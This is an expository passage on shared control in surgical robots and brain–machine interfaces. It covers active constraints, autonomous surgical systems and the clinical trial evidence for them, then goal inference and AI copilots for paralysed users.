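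With other robots, the surgeon stands beside the patient and holds the same tool as the machine. Mako, a robotic arm for joint replacement that Stryker now sells, is the most widely used example. Another is the Steady-Hand Robot, which engineers at Johns Hopkins University designed for microsurgery, including eye surgery.

The Steady-Hand Robot steadies the surgeon's hand without a filter. Its geared motors are too stiff to push by hand, so a sensor measures the force the surgeon applies and the motors move the tool at a speed proportional to that force. The tool stops when the surgeon lets go. Abbott, Marayong and Okamura (2007), in *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*, write the relationship between force and velocity as v = K·f, where v is the velocity, K the gain and f the force.

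Suppose the gain is 1 millimetre per second for each newton. A steady push of half a newton moves the tool half a millimetre in a second. A tremor of the same strength that reverses direction about ten times a second moves it less than a hundredth of a millimetre either way, because each push is too brief to move it further.

Robots for joint replacement also differ in how they control the surgeon's cut. NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments, compared six systems. With Mako, VELYS and the handheld CORI, the surgeon cuts the bone directly while the machine keeps the tool within a boundary or plane. With ApolloKnee, ROSA and SkyWalker, cutting is indirect. The robot lines up a guide and the surgeon saws along it, so the robot's main job is finished before the cut begins. The word "robotic" on a consent form may refer to either type of system.

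### Forbidden regions and guided paths

Abbott and colleagues compare an active constraint to a ruler. A person drawing along a ruler still moves the pencil, but draws a straighter line and draws it faster. A robot can provide the same help with an edge of any shape, and can make the edge hard or soft.

The surgeon can move the tool while the robot sets limits because the software treats directions differently. A tool that felt heavy in every direction would only tire the surgeon. *Active Constraints/Virtual Fixtures* (Bowyer, Davies and Rodriguez y Baena, 2014), a survey of the technique, includes this unequal treatment in its description.

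When the tool enters a forbidden region, the robot in the simplest version pushes back with a force proportional to the depth of penetration:

F = k·d

Here d is the tool's depth past the boundary and k is the boundary's stiffness. With a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre, a tool that goes a quarter of a millimetre past the boundary meets a force of 5 newtons. A surgeon who pushes against the boundary with 30 newtons will move the tool 1.5 millimetres past it. Designers usually add a damping force that grows with speed, so that the tool does not bounce off the boundary.

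This is the same spring as in a haptic steering wheel, except that it acts only on one side of a line. The tool must enter the forbidden region at least slightly before the robot resists, and designers cannot fix this by raising the stiffness k indefinitely, because a very stiff boundary becomes unstable. The spring also stores energy, so if the surgeon relaxes while pressing against the boundary, the robot may push the tool back in a way nobody intended.

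Robots like the Steady-Hand avoid both problems. The tool moves only when the motors move it, so the software can leave out any movement into the forbidden region. The boundary is then as stiff as the robot itself, and it can only remove movement.

In a teleoperated system, engineers also have to choose where to put the boundary. Abbott and colleagues found that a boundary acting on the surgeon's handle was best at stopping the surgeon from moving the instrument into the forbidden region, while one acting on the instrument was better at resisting disturbances on the patient's side.

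With a guidance constraint, the software works out a preferred direction at each moment, usually along the path or back towards it. It then splits the surgeon's force into a component in that direction and a component across it. The first passes in full and only a fraction of the second gets through:

v = K·(f_along + c·f_across)

The cross fraction c lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the gain is 1 millimetre per second per newton, the cross fraction is 0.1, and the first axis is the preferred direction. If the surgeon pushes with a force of (3, 4) newtons, the tool moves at (3, 0.4) millimetres per second. The tool therefore moves less than 8 degrees away from the path, although the surgeon pushed 53 degrees away from it.

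| Cross fraction c | Velocity of the tool (mm/s) | Angle between movement and path | Force needed to move 1 mm/s sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | (3, 4) | 53° | 1 N |
| 0.5 | (3, 2) | 34° | 2 N |
| 0.1 | (3, 0.4) | 8° | 10 N |
| 0 (hard guidance) | (3, 0) | 0° | No force is enough |

The last column shows how much authority the surgeon keeps. With soft guidance, a surgeon who disagrees with the path can leave it by pushing harder. With hard guidance, the surgeon controls only whether and how fast the tool moves along the path.

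Abbott and colleagues tested this trade-off on the Steady-Hand Robot. People followed a wavy line more accurately with hard or soft guidance than with none, but not significantly faster. In other trials they had to leave the line to reach a target or go around an obstacle, as a surgeon would if the software had put the path in the wrong place. Stronger guidance made these trials slower and slightly increased errors.

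Surgeons can use several constraints at once. One experimental program guided the tip of a tool along a path while keeping its shaft out of forbidden regions, which matters when the tool reaches its target through a narrow opening. Abbink and colleagues list other laboratory versions for heart surgery, sinus surgery and flexible endoscopes. One for eye surgery used live microscope video to set a boundary to stop the instrument from going too deep into a membrane on the retina. All of these were still experimental in 2018, long after surgeons had begun to use boundaries in bone surgery.

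### Matching the scan to the patient

Surgeons first used robot-enforced boundaries on bone because of registration, the matching of a scan to the patient on the table. The surgical plan uses the scan's coordinates, but the robot moves in the operating room's coordinates, so software must map one onto the other before the robot can enforce a boundary drawn on the scan.

With Mako, the process starts with a CT scan, from which a specialist builds a model of the patient's bones. During the operation, the surgeon fixes marker pins to the bone so that the system can follow its position. The surgeon then touches a probe to a series of points on the bone's surface. Software looks for the rotation R and the shift t that bring the matching points on the scan as close as possible to the points the surgeon touched, typically by minimising

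Σ |R·pᵢ + t − qᵢ|²

where pᵢ is a point on the scan and qᵢ is the corresponding point on the patient. After that, if the leg moves, the markers move with it and the software moves the boundary too.

The pins carry a small risk of fracture or infection, which the registration of RACER-Hip, a trial of Mako in hip replacement, puts at less than one in 1,000. ISRCTN's *Comparing the clinical and cost-effectiveness of robotic assisted total hip replacement* (2021) describes three pins around the hip, each of which needs an extra incision. Some systems don't need the scan. CORI, for example, builds its model of the joint during the operation.

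Everything the robot does afterwards depends on R and t. If the shift is wrong by a millimetre, every boundary is wrong by a millimetre, and the robot will enforce it just as firmly. Errors in rotation are harder to notice because they grow with distance. An error of one degree makes no difference at the centre of rotation but moves a boundary by nearly 0.9 millimetres at a point 5 centimetres away. A boundary normally feels the same to the surgeon whether the match is good or poor. Abbink and colleagues mention navigation displays that draw an ellipse around the tool to show the uncertainty in its position, and they want an equivalent for the forces the surgeon feels.

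One rotation and one shift are enough to align a scan with the patient only if the anatomy keeps its shape. Bone does, which is why Imperial College London's *Active constraints for robot-assisted neurosurgery* calls orthopaedic surgery an unusually rigid environment. In most other operations the surgeon handles soft tissue, which moves and changes shape when touched. Even a day later, a scan of the bowel is a poor guide to its shape. The machine therefore needs live images to keep locating soft tissue while the surgeon works.

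### Straighter knees, similar patients

Imperial College's laboratory developed the first active constraints for orthopaedic surgery in a robot called Acrobot, short for Active Constraint Robot. Cobb, Henckel and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial of partial knee replacement in 27 patients (28 knees), reported in *Hands-on robotic unicompartmental knee replacement* (2006). The main measure was the angle between thigh bone and shin bone, seen from the front on a CT scan. This angle was within 2 degrees of the plan in every knee in the Acrobot group, compared with 40% of knees operated on with conventional instruments. The robotic operations took longer. Pain and function scores tended to favour the robot over the first three months, but the trial was far too small to confirm a benefit.

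Constraints also help people who have not done the operation before. In *Evidence for robots*, 16 inexperienced surgeons, eight of them using a constrained robot, performed partial knee replacements on dry bones over three weeks. Both groups got faster, and the robot group placed the implant more accurately.

Twenty years after the Acrobot trial, RACER-Knee tested whether patients notice the difference between total knee replacement with Mako and with conventional instruments. The trial involved 33 surgeons and 339 patients at ten British hospitals. The public National Institute for Health and Care Research and Stryker funded it, and Stryker had no part in the analysis.

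The researchers hid the treatment from patients unusually well. Everyone had the same CT scan beforehand, and patients in the conventional group received small incisions where the robot's pins would have gone (Vaishya, 2026, *RACER-Knee Trial*). This mattered because people who know they have had a robotic operation may expect to feel better, and the main outcome was a questionnaire, the Forgotten Joint Score. It runs from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean patients are less aware of their artificial joint in daily life.

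| One year after surgery, unless stated | Mako | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 168 | 171 |
| Forgotten Joint Score | 49.2 | 50.2 |
| Difference between planned and achieved leg alignment | 2.0° | 2.8° |
| Patients with serious adverse events | 16 | 16 |
| Time in surgery | 10.5 minutes longer | |
| Cost per operation | About £950 more | |

After adjustment, the robotic group scored 1.5 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.5 points lower to 4.5 points higher. The researchers had decided in advance that a gain of 12 points would be worthwhile, and this result rules out an average benefit of that size with reasonable confidence. Pain, walking and time to discharge were also similar between the groups.

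There are two likely reasons why better cutting did not help. First, alignment improved by less than a degree on average, and conventional surgery was already quite accurate. Second, surgeons don't know exactly where a knee implant should go for a given patient. Edward Davis, who co-led the trial, says in the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes* that surgeons need to understand the ideal position better before they can take advantage of the robot's precision. An active constraint can only enforce the plan it is given, and the surgeons in RACER-Knee chose their own approach to alignment, so the trial tested their plans as well as the robot.

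The Australian trial RASKAL compared robotic surgery with computer navigation, which shows the surgeon where to cut but doesn't restrain the hand. ANZCTR's *RASKAL* (2021) registers it as a two-by-two trial, which also compared two ways of aligning the knee in the same patients. Among 303 patients, those who had robotic surgery did not differ significantly from those who had navigation on a score covering pain, function and quality of life. This comparison is more relevant to shared control than RACER-Knee, because both groups had a computer-generated plan and the robot mainly added physical restraint.

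Mohammad and colleagues used the UK's National Joint Registry for two much larger studies in September 2026. HealthDay's *Implant, Patient Survival Do Not Differ* (2026) gives the main results. Among 666,283 total hip replacements, 10,203 of them robotic, 98.8% of implants in both groups were still in place after five years. For total knee replacements, the figures were 98.6% with a robot and 98.5% without. Partial knee replacements did slightly worse with a robot, at 96.4% against 97.8%, but the risk of a repeat operation did not differ significantly.

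Hip patients in the robotic group were, however, about half as likely to need another operation to correct a wrongly positioned implant. An accurate boundary should prevent that error, but it accounts for too few repeat operations to change the total.

These studies are observational. The researchers matched patients on factors including age, diagnosis, implant type and how many operations the surgeon performed, but could not match them on anything the registry did not record. According to Hindustan Times' *Robotic hip, knee surgeries no better than conventional ones*, follow-up averaged only two and a half years, and a slightly crooked implant may take much longer to wear out. The RACER-Knee team will follow its patients for ten years. RACER-Hip aimed to recruit 378 patients, and its register entry had no results in May 2026.

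Some studies do report better outcomes for patients. *Imageless handheld robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty showed better clinical outcomes*, a randomised trial by Bollars, Nathwani and colleagues, found an advantage for a handheld robot one year after surgery, though they call their results preliminary. *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty demonstrates superior early functional outcomes*, a German comparison of 845 patients, also favoured the robot. However, the hospital's scheduling system assigned patients to surgeons, and the robotic group also had a more personalised alignment plan, so better surgeons or better plans could explain the difference. *Robotic Assisted Versus Manual Unicompartmental Knee Arthroplasty* (Kanakala, Sugand and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 comparative studies of partial knee replacement and found that the odds of complications were about a third lower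 with a robot, with a confidence interval from a reduction of more than half to almost none.

RACER-Knee is stronger evidence than these because it was randomised and masked. For total knee replacement, the evidence suggests that surgeons cut closer to the plan with Mako but that patients are no better off after a year. Hospitals have adopted it anyway, and surgeons now use robots in 6% of knee replacements in the UK, 16% in the US and 42% in Australia.

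Teleoperated robots have a better record with patients, at least in some operations. ICT&health's *Robotchirurgie verlaagt kans op heroperatie niet altijd* contrasts the registry studies with a randomised British trial in 338 people with bladder cancer. Within 90 days, 21% of patients were back in hospital after robotic surgery, compared with 32% after open surgery. Much of this benefit may come from operating through small incisions instead of a large one. Small incisions can't be the whole explanation in colorectal cancer, where a study of 578 patients found less pain and lower opioid use after robotic surgery than after ordinary keyhole surgery, which also uses them. None of these operations required the robot to be programmed with areas to avoid.

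### Robots that perform whole steps

Other engineers and surgeons think the robot should do more than restrain the surgeon's hand. If the robot has a good plan that is accurately matched to the patient, they see little reason for a surgeon to guide the cut by hand. De Winter makes a similar argument about steering.

Surgeons first used ROBODOC, the supervisory system for milling bone, on a patient in 1992. It cut the cavity in the thigh bone for a hip implant, and it spread to German hospitals later in the decade. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* covers its first 100 knee replacements, which Martin Börner performed in Frankfurt. In 97 of them, the leg's alignment matched the plan with no measurable error, and the other three were within 1 degree. The time per operation fell from 130 minutes to between 90 and 100. In five cases, technical problems forced the surgeon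 to finish by hand.

Results were worse for hip replacement. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, randomly assigned 154 patients to surgery with ROBODOC or manual surgery. The robot positioned the implant more accurately and left the legs closer to equal in length. But the system failed in 13 of 74 operations, which surgeons then completed by hand. Of the 61 patients whose operations were completed with the robot, 11 later dislocated the hip, compared with 3 of 80 in the manual group. When surgeons reoperated on patients from the robotic group, they found a torn tendon in the muscle that steadies the hip.

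ROBODOC cut the bone to the right shape, but the muscle around it was damaged. The robot's plan covered the bone and implant but not the soft tissue that had to be moved aside for the cutter. A surgeon guiding the tool by hand might have noticed the strain on the muscle, so this trial gives some support to keeping the surgeon's hand on the tool. However, a different surgical approach or a smaller cutter might also have prevented the damage.

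Long-term results for knees are more reassuring. *Computer and robotic – assisted total knee arthroplasty* lists four comparisons of ROBODOC with conventional surgery over 10 to 15 years. Implants lasted longer with the robot in one comparison, of 71 robotic and 42 conventional knees. The other three, including one with 724 knees in each group, showed no difference. So autonomous milling and active constraints have much the same results: implants sit closer to the plan, but patients mostly do about as well as they would with conventional surgery.

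Soft tissue is a harder test for autonomy because the robot cannot rely on a scan. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) joins two ends of bowel, a task in which a badly placed stitch can cause a dangerous leak. In 2016 it did this in live pigs through an open incision. In 2022, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues moved the task to keyhole surgery (*Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis*).

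STAR measures the tissue repeatedly instead of registering it to a fixed scan. A three-dimensional camera maps the bowel, and fluorescent markers on the tissue help the software track it. The software proposes where to put the stitches, and the operator chooses among the plans. The robot then sews, timing its stitches to the animal's breathing. If the tissue changes shape too much, the software prompts the operator to approve a new plan. In tests on artificial bowel, STAR placed stitches more consistently than expert surgeons working by hand or with a teleoperated robot. The 2022 study then used STAR in four live pigs, and people still corrected some stitches.

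STAR's engineers specified how it should sew, whereas SRT-H, a later system from some of the same researchers at Johns Hopkins, learned from recordings of people operating. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the system to do one stage of gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon closes a duct and an artery with clips and then cuts them. The stage consists of 17 tasks, such as grasping, placing a clip and bringing in the scissors.

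SRT-H divides the work between two neural networks. One uses the camera images to choose the next task and outputs it as a short instruction in ordinary language. The other turns the instruction and the images into movements of the robot's arms. If a grasp misses, the first network can issue a correction, such as an instruction to move an arm slightly to one side. A person can also give corrections by voice, and the researchers can use them for further training.

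SRT-H completed all 17 tasks without human help on each of eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data, though it was slower than an expert surgeon. This is a big step beyond milling bone, since the anatomy varied and nobody had drawn a path for the instruments. However, the organs were outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes in eight attempts are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 30%. Clipping the wrong duct can injure a patient for life, so a hospital would need evidence from hundreds of operations, most of them difficult.

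### Levels of autonomy

Surgeons and engineers often place surgical robots on a scale like the one for self-driving cars. Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed the surgical scale in *Medical robotics* (2017), and the examples below follow from their definitions.

| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements, perhaps scaled down | da Vinci |
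| 1. Robot assistance | Guides or restricts the tool while the surgeon keeps continuous control | Mako |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a task that the surgeon has specified and started | ROBODOC |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Proposes plans, then carries out the one the surgeon selects | STAR in 2022 |
| 4. High autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | None in routine use |
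| 5. Full autonomy | Performs a whole operation without a person | None |

Shared control is Level 1. From Level 2 up, the surgeon supervises. SRT-H is hard to place because its software chooses each movement and corrects its own mistakes, as a high-level system would, but only within one short stage of an operation.

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, applied a similar scale to every surgical robot that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of the 49 they found, 86% were at Level 1, 6% were at Level 3 and none were higher. Their scale starts at Level 1, so it groups robots that only follow the surgeon's hand with robots that can stop it. The count also gives a rarely used machine the same weight as da Vinci. Even so, it shows that surgeons still control the movements of most of these robots, more than thirty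 years after ROBODOC first milled a bone without a surgeon's hand guiding it.

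## Brain–machine interfaces: the machine infers the goal

A surgeon's hand gives a robot a precise, continuous signal, but someone paralysed from the neck down may be able to send a robot arm only a rough direction, or choose between two or three commands every few seconds. Most engineers who add shared control to brain–machine interfaces therefore let the user choose the goal and have the machine infer it from the signal and control the movement precisely.

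The case for shared control is strongest where direct control fails. Suppose a user can bring a robot hand near a cup but usually knocks the cup over. By giving up some control over the last few centimetres, the user gains control over whether they get a drink. Ordinary actions suit this division because the movement is fairly predictable once someone has chosen a goal, as the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández says in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). He adds that the hard part is identifying the goal.

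### From brain activity to a command

Surgeons can implant small grids of electrodes that pick up electrical spikes from nearby neurons. Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, counted the spikes on each electrode every 20 or 30 milliseconds. They assumed that the firing rate depended on the movement the user was trying to make:

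f = b₀ + bx·vx + by·vy + bz·vz + bg·vg

Here f is the square root of the firing rate, vx, vy and vz are the hand's intended velocities in three directions, and vg is the speed at which it opens or closes. The b values measure how strongly that electrode responds to each. The researchers estimated them from activity recorded while participants watched a robot arm move and tried to move it themselves. The software then used the model in reverse to find the velocities that best fitted the activity on all the electrodes at once. It also smoothed the activity over nearly half a second, which steadied the arm but made it slower to respond.

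Electroencephalography (EEG) uses scalp electrodes, which need no surgery but record the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons, blurred by the skull. A decoder can usually tell only a few mental states apart from this signal. In *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2020) used a 14-electrode headset and kept only the rhythms between 8 and 30 hertz. Eight times a second, a classifier used the last second of signal to estimate the probability that the user was imagining a push rather than resting. This probability set the speed of a robot arm but not its direction, so the engineers tracked the user's eyes to get the direction.

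Neither kind of decoder lets the user and the machine push against each other, as a driver and a car can through a haptic steering wheel. One of Downey's participants could still feel her arm but could not move it. A force on her hand might have informed her, but she could not have pushed back. Experimental implants can restore some sense of touch by stimulating the brain, but the user still has no working muscle to push with. In the 2016 study, participants had to watch the robot arm to see what the machine was doing. That falls short of Abbink's first axiom, that a person should perceive the machine's influence before the tool moves.

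### Blending a brain command with a grasp

Downey's group, at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, wanted the robot to help with grasping without taking over the task. Two earlier systems with implants had handed control to the robot. In one, the robot grasped an object automatically when the hand came near, and the user could not cancel the grasp. In the other, the user used a brain command to start a programmed drinking movement.

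In the Pittsburgh system, a camera above the arm recognised objects from a library. The researchers had already defined good hand positions for grasping each one. Around each position, the software placed an invisible cone 25 centimetres long, which widened away from the object. Outside the cone, the user alone controlled where the hand went. When the hand entered it, the software assumed that the user wanted the object and began to blend two velocities:

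C = (1 − α)·R + α·B

C is the velocity sent to the arm, R the robot's own choice and B the velocity decoded from the user's brain. The user's share, α, depends on the hand's distance from the grasping position:

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−11.6·D + 6.9))

D is a scaled distance that runs from 1 at the far end of the cone to 0 at the grasp. The formula is the same weighted average as in a steer-by-wire car, with α in place of λ, but the weight changes as the hand moves.

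The last column of the table follows from the first formula. If the robot is moving the hand towards the object, the user can back away only by commanding a speed in the opposite direction that is more than (1 − α)/α times the robot's.

| D | Distance from grasp, roughly | User's share α | Speed needed to back away, as a multiple of the robot's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 cm | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 19 cm | 0.86 | 0.2 |
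| 0.5 | 12.5 cm | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 6 cm | 0.02 | 55 |
| 0 | At the grasp | 0.001 | About 990 |

Authority over the hand's position passes to the robot quite suddenly. The user and the robot have equal shares about 15 centimetres from the grasp, and over the next few centimetres the user's share falls to a quarter. Someone who wants a different object can therefore turn away easily in the outer part of the cone, but hardly at all near the object. The robot hand stays open until it reaches the grasping position, and even then it closes only on the user's command. After a secure grasp, the user regains full control of where the hand goes.

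Downey and colleagues describe α as reflecting the system's growing certainty about what the user wants, but the formula contains only distance. The system therefore treats a hand that drifts into the cone by accident the same as one the user aimed there. The robot then pulls the hand closer, which raises the supposed certainty further, although the user has given no new sign of wanting the object.

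Both participants stood to benefit from assistance. The first was a woman of 54 who had received her implants 31 months earlier. She had once controlled a robot arm in ten dimensions, including separate hand shapes, but her signals had deteriorated and she now had unreliable control of four. The second was a man of 28 whose electrodes lay mainly in a sensory area of the brain instead of the motor cortex. Each had two minutes to pick up a cube and place it on a box. The researchers randomised the order of assisted and unassisted blocks and did not tell participants which they were doing. Participants could still tell when the assistance was active, so their difficulty ratings were not blind.

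| | Woman, brain control alone | Woman, with assistance | Man, brain control alone | Man, with assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 22% | 78% | 0% | 46% |
| Average difficulty (1 to 10) | 7.7 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 4.4 |

In successful trials, assistance shortened the hand's median path before the first grasp attempt from 2.04 metres to 0.70. The path barely changed while the woman carried the cube, when the robot was no longer guiding position. On average, the machine gave some kind of help for about half of each successful assisted trial.

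These trials used only one object, so they could not show whether the user was choosing it. The man therefore also did a test with two cubes 10 centimetres apart. The researchers told him, but not the robot, which cube to lift. He lifted the correct cube in 92% of 24 assisted trials, compared with 46% of 24 unassisted ones, and his median time for a success fell from 26.3 to 8.3 seconds. He lifted the wrong cube once with assistance and never without it, but in unassisted trials he often pushed the right cube out of reach or ran out of time. So even a poor signal was enough to choose between neighbouring objects, provided the robot handled the grasp. The evidence comes from one person and identical cubes whose grasps the researchers had programmed.

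*Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015), an earlier paper on the same system, notes that most shared-control designs either switch control between person and robot or blend their commands linearly. Both need an estimate of what the person is trying to do, and distance provides the crudest one.

### Estimating the goal from noisy commands

A more general method keeps a probability for every possible goal and updates it with each command. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a goal g after a command u is

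P(g | u) ∝ P(u | g) × P(g)

P(g) is the probability that g is the goal before the command u arrives, and P(u | g) is the probability that the user would produce u if g were the goal. The software multiplies the two for each goal and rescales the results to add up to 1. The starting probabilities can include context, so a cup might start with a higher probability if the user has just picked up a kettle.

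Suppose there is a cup on the left and another on the right, and the decoder reports the user's intended direction correctly 70% of the time. The machine might estimate the probability that the user wants each cup and set its share of control to the difference, so that it does nothing while the two probabilities are equal.

| Decoded commands so far | Probability of left cup | Probability of right cup | Machine's share |
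|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Left | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Left, left | 84% | 16% | 0.69 |
| Left, left, left | 93% | 7% | 0.85 |
| Left, left, left, right | 84% | 16% | 0.69 |

Three unreliable commands together indicate the user's goal fairly reliably, and one contrary command reduces the machine's help without cancelling it. *Goal Estimation-based Adaptive Shared Control for Brain-Machine Interfaces Remote Robot Navigation* (Muraoka, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to a mobile robot, which receives brain commands infrequently, in separate steps and with errors. The software estimates the destination from those commands, issues its own smoother, more frequent commands, and adjusts how much it helps according to its confidence in the estimate.

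The calculation assumes that the user's true goal is on the software's list and that the decoder's errors are independent. In real use, both assumptions sometimes fail. If the user wants to push the left cup out of the way, the software will still infer that they want to pick it up. Brain signals also drift, and a decoder that has become biased to the left will produce a series of left commands whatever the user intends. The software then treats repeated errors from one fault as independent evidence, so it may assign a high probability to the wrong cup and move the arm there.

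Assistance also changes the evidence about the user's goal. Once the arm is moving the right way, many users will relax and send weaker commands, so the software needs a model of how people behave when they are being helped. It should at least infer the goal from the user's commands before they are blended with its own, because the assistance partly determines how the arm moves.

### Wheelchairs that share the turning

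Wheelchairs were an early target for brain control because they move in only two dimensions. They are also heavy and carry a person, so a late command is dangerous. *Independent Mobility Achieved through a Wireless Brain-Machine Interface*, which argues for implants, puts the delay in some EEG wheelchairs at several seconds. At half a metre per second, a three-second delay carries the user a metre and a half, far enough to pass a doorway. The paper describes other EEG wheelchairs as needing a great deal of machine intelligence to guide them.

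In some early designs, the user steered continuously. *Progress in EEG-Based Brain Robot Interaction Systems* describes one in which people imagined moving the left hand to turn left, thought of associated words to turn right, and rested to go forward. Keeping this up is tiring. *EEG-Based BCI Control Schemes for Lower-Limb Assistive-Robots* describes how Carlson and Millán reduced the effort by adding shared control to a commercial wheelchair. The user gives a left or right command when a turn is needed, and sonar sensors and webcams help the chair avoid obstacles, so person and machine share the decision about where to turn.

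Other engineers let the user pick a destination from a list. In one such wheelchair, the user watched for the desired option to flash, and the flash produced a brain response that EEG could detect. This method was reliable but slow, so the engineers added a faster signal, based on imagined movement, for stopping. The wheelchair was under supervisory control for most of the journey and could go only to places already on the list.

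Designers who keep the user involved in steering can combine brain commands with information about the surroundings by gating, fusion or regulation. A wheelchair in a corridor might, for example, receive a command to turn left when there is a wall on that side.

With gating, the situation determines whether the chair follows or ignores a command. The mobile robot in *Intelligent Control System for Brain-Controlled Mobile Robot Using Self-Learning Neuro-Fuzzy Approach* goes forward by default and turns when the user tells it to, but the software interrupts the user's commands and drives by itself when it infers that the user needs help. In 2007, the wheelchair in *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving* already filtered brain commands according to context.

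With fusion, the system always combines the user's command with information about obstacles. If the user signals left beside a wall, the chair might move slightly left within the corridor and turn at the next opening. *Shared Intelligence for Robot Teleoperation via BMI* describes a mobile robot that combines the user's wishes with its own rules about the situation to choose where to go next. Thirteen healthy people drove it through a crowded office using a keyboard or imagined movements.

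Regulation adjusts the amount of help to the user's condition. The chair might follow a left command closely on a morning when the decoder is working well, and rely more on its sensors in the afternoon when the user is tired. According to Robohub's *Long-term control of brain-computer interfaces by users with locked-in syndrome*, a fixed setting is a poor fit for the people who most need these devices because their brain signals, and so their performance, tend to fluctuate more than other people's.

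These methods cannot entirely replace the user's skill. In *Learning to control a BMI-driven wheelchair for people with severe tetraplegia*, Tonin, Perdikis and colleagues (2022) trained three people to drive an EEG wheelchair with shared control. The two who navigated well were also the two whose decoding accuracy improved and whose brain activity changed measurably during training. Three people are too few to prove the connection, but the result suggests that an assistive device may still require its user to learn. The machine can steer between turns only if it receives a usable command for each turn.

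### Brain responses to mistakes

People who can't use a joystick need another way to signal that the machine is doing the wrong thing. One candidate is the error-related potential, a change in EEG that appears within about half a second of the user noticing a mistake, including one made by a machine. It requires no deliberate action. If a robot arm turns towards the wrong cup, the response may occur before the user could have produced an ordinary brain command.

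Software must recognise the response from a single noisy example, which is difficult. Suppose the robot chooses wrongly in 10 of every 100 actions, and a detector catches 80% of those mistakes but also reacts to 20% of the correct actions. The detector will raise 8 true alarms and 18 false ones, so a robot that reversed its action at every alarm would undo more correct actions than mistakes.

The software can also use the same detector's output as evidence about the goal. In the earlier example, it gave the left cup a probability of 84% after two left commands. If the arm moves left and the detector then reports an error, Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 58%. The machine's share of control drops from 0.69 to 0.15, so the arm largely waits for the user's next command. Error signals suit actions with a clear start, such as choosing a cup or a turning, because during a long, smooth movement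 it is much harder to tell which moment the brain was reacting to.

### The UCLA copilots

*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee et al., 2025), from Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, is the best-known recent attempt to make EEG practical with shared control. The study included three people without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down. A neural network extracted features from the EEG, and a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with each new measurement, turned them into a movement. Two separate AI copilots then helped complete the task.

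The first copilot guided a computer cursor. Participants had to move the cursor to one of eight targets arranged in a circle and hold it there for half a second. The copilot was a neural network with a memory of recent events, trained by trial and reward. In *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (Hart, 2025), Sangjoon Lee, one of the developers, says that the copilot infers intent from the surroundings, the task, the history of control and the decoder's current output. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the copilot raised the target hit rate 2.1-fold in the healthy participants and 3.9-fold in the paralysed man.

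The second copilot worked with a robot arm above a table. A camera and image-recognition software located four blocks and four crosses marking where blocks could go. The user steered the arm across the table, and when it came within 2.54 centimetres of an available block or cross, the robot picked up or put down a block by itself. Like the Pittsburgh system, the UCLA copilot inferred the goal mostly from what the arm was close to, but the Pittsburgh users decided for themselves when to close the hand.

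UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the paralysed participant moved four blocks to their assigned crosses in about six and a half minutes with the AI copilot's help. His success rate was 93%, and he could not do the task without the copilot.

A simpler test, in which participants had to move only one block, gives a less flattering figure.

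| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First healthy participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second healthy participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third healthy participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The rules probably explain much of the difference between 93% and 10 out of 32. A single-block trial ended as soon as the participant put the block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of moving. In the four-block task, he could pick up a misplaced block and try again. So the copilot made the task possible for him, but it was still difficult, and his success depended on having time to correct mistakes.

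The results also give little indication of how many people could use the system. Lee and colleagues tested two more people with paralysed legs, but their EEG did not change enough when they attempted leg movements, and the researchers did not look for other mental tasks that might have worked. The man who took part was paralysed only from the waist down, so he would not need a robot arm. Fernández points out that the study had only one patient and no control group, and that the tasks did not imitate daily life.

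### Reading the goal once

If the machine can work out the goal, it may not need the user's signal during the movement. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by combining recordings from monkeys' brains with a simulated robot. The software converted a short burst of activity in brain areas that plan and produce movement into a goal. It held that goal fixed while a separate learned controller used cameras to find and lift a cube.

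The researchers checked that the brain signal determined which cube the robot chose. Every scene contained three cubes, and each had been the target during the robot's training, so the robot could not identify the target from the picture alone. The researchers then swapped in brain signals recorded while the monkey reached in another direction. In 16 of these scenes, another cube lay in the new direction. The robot lifted that cube 13 times and lifted nothing the other 3 times.

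The robot's success also depended on the form in which the software passed on the goal. The robot completed 81% of grasps when it received a pattern of 128 numbers derived from the monkey's brain activity, but 69% when it received only a label for the direction. An average pattern for each direction worked just as well, so the improvement did not come from extra detail about the brain activity at that particular moment. The software could also read the goal before the monkey moved, which is promising for people who cannot move at all.

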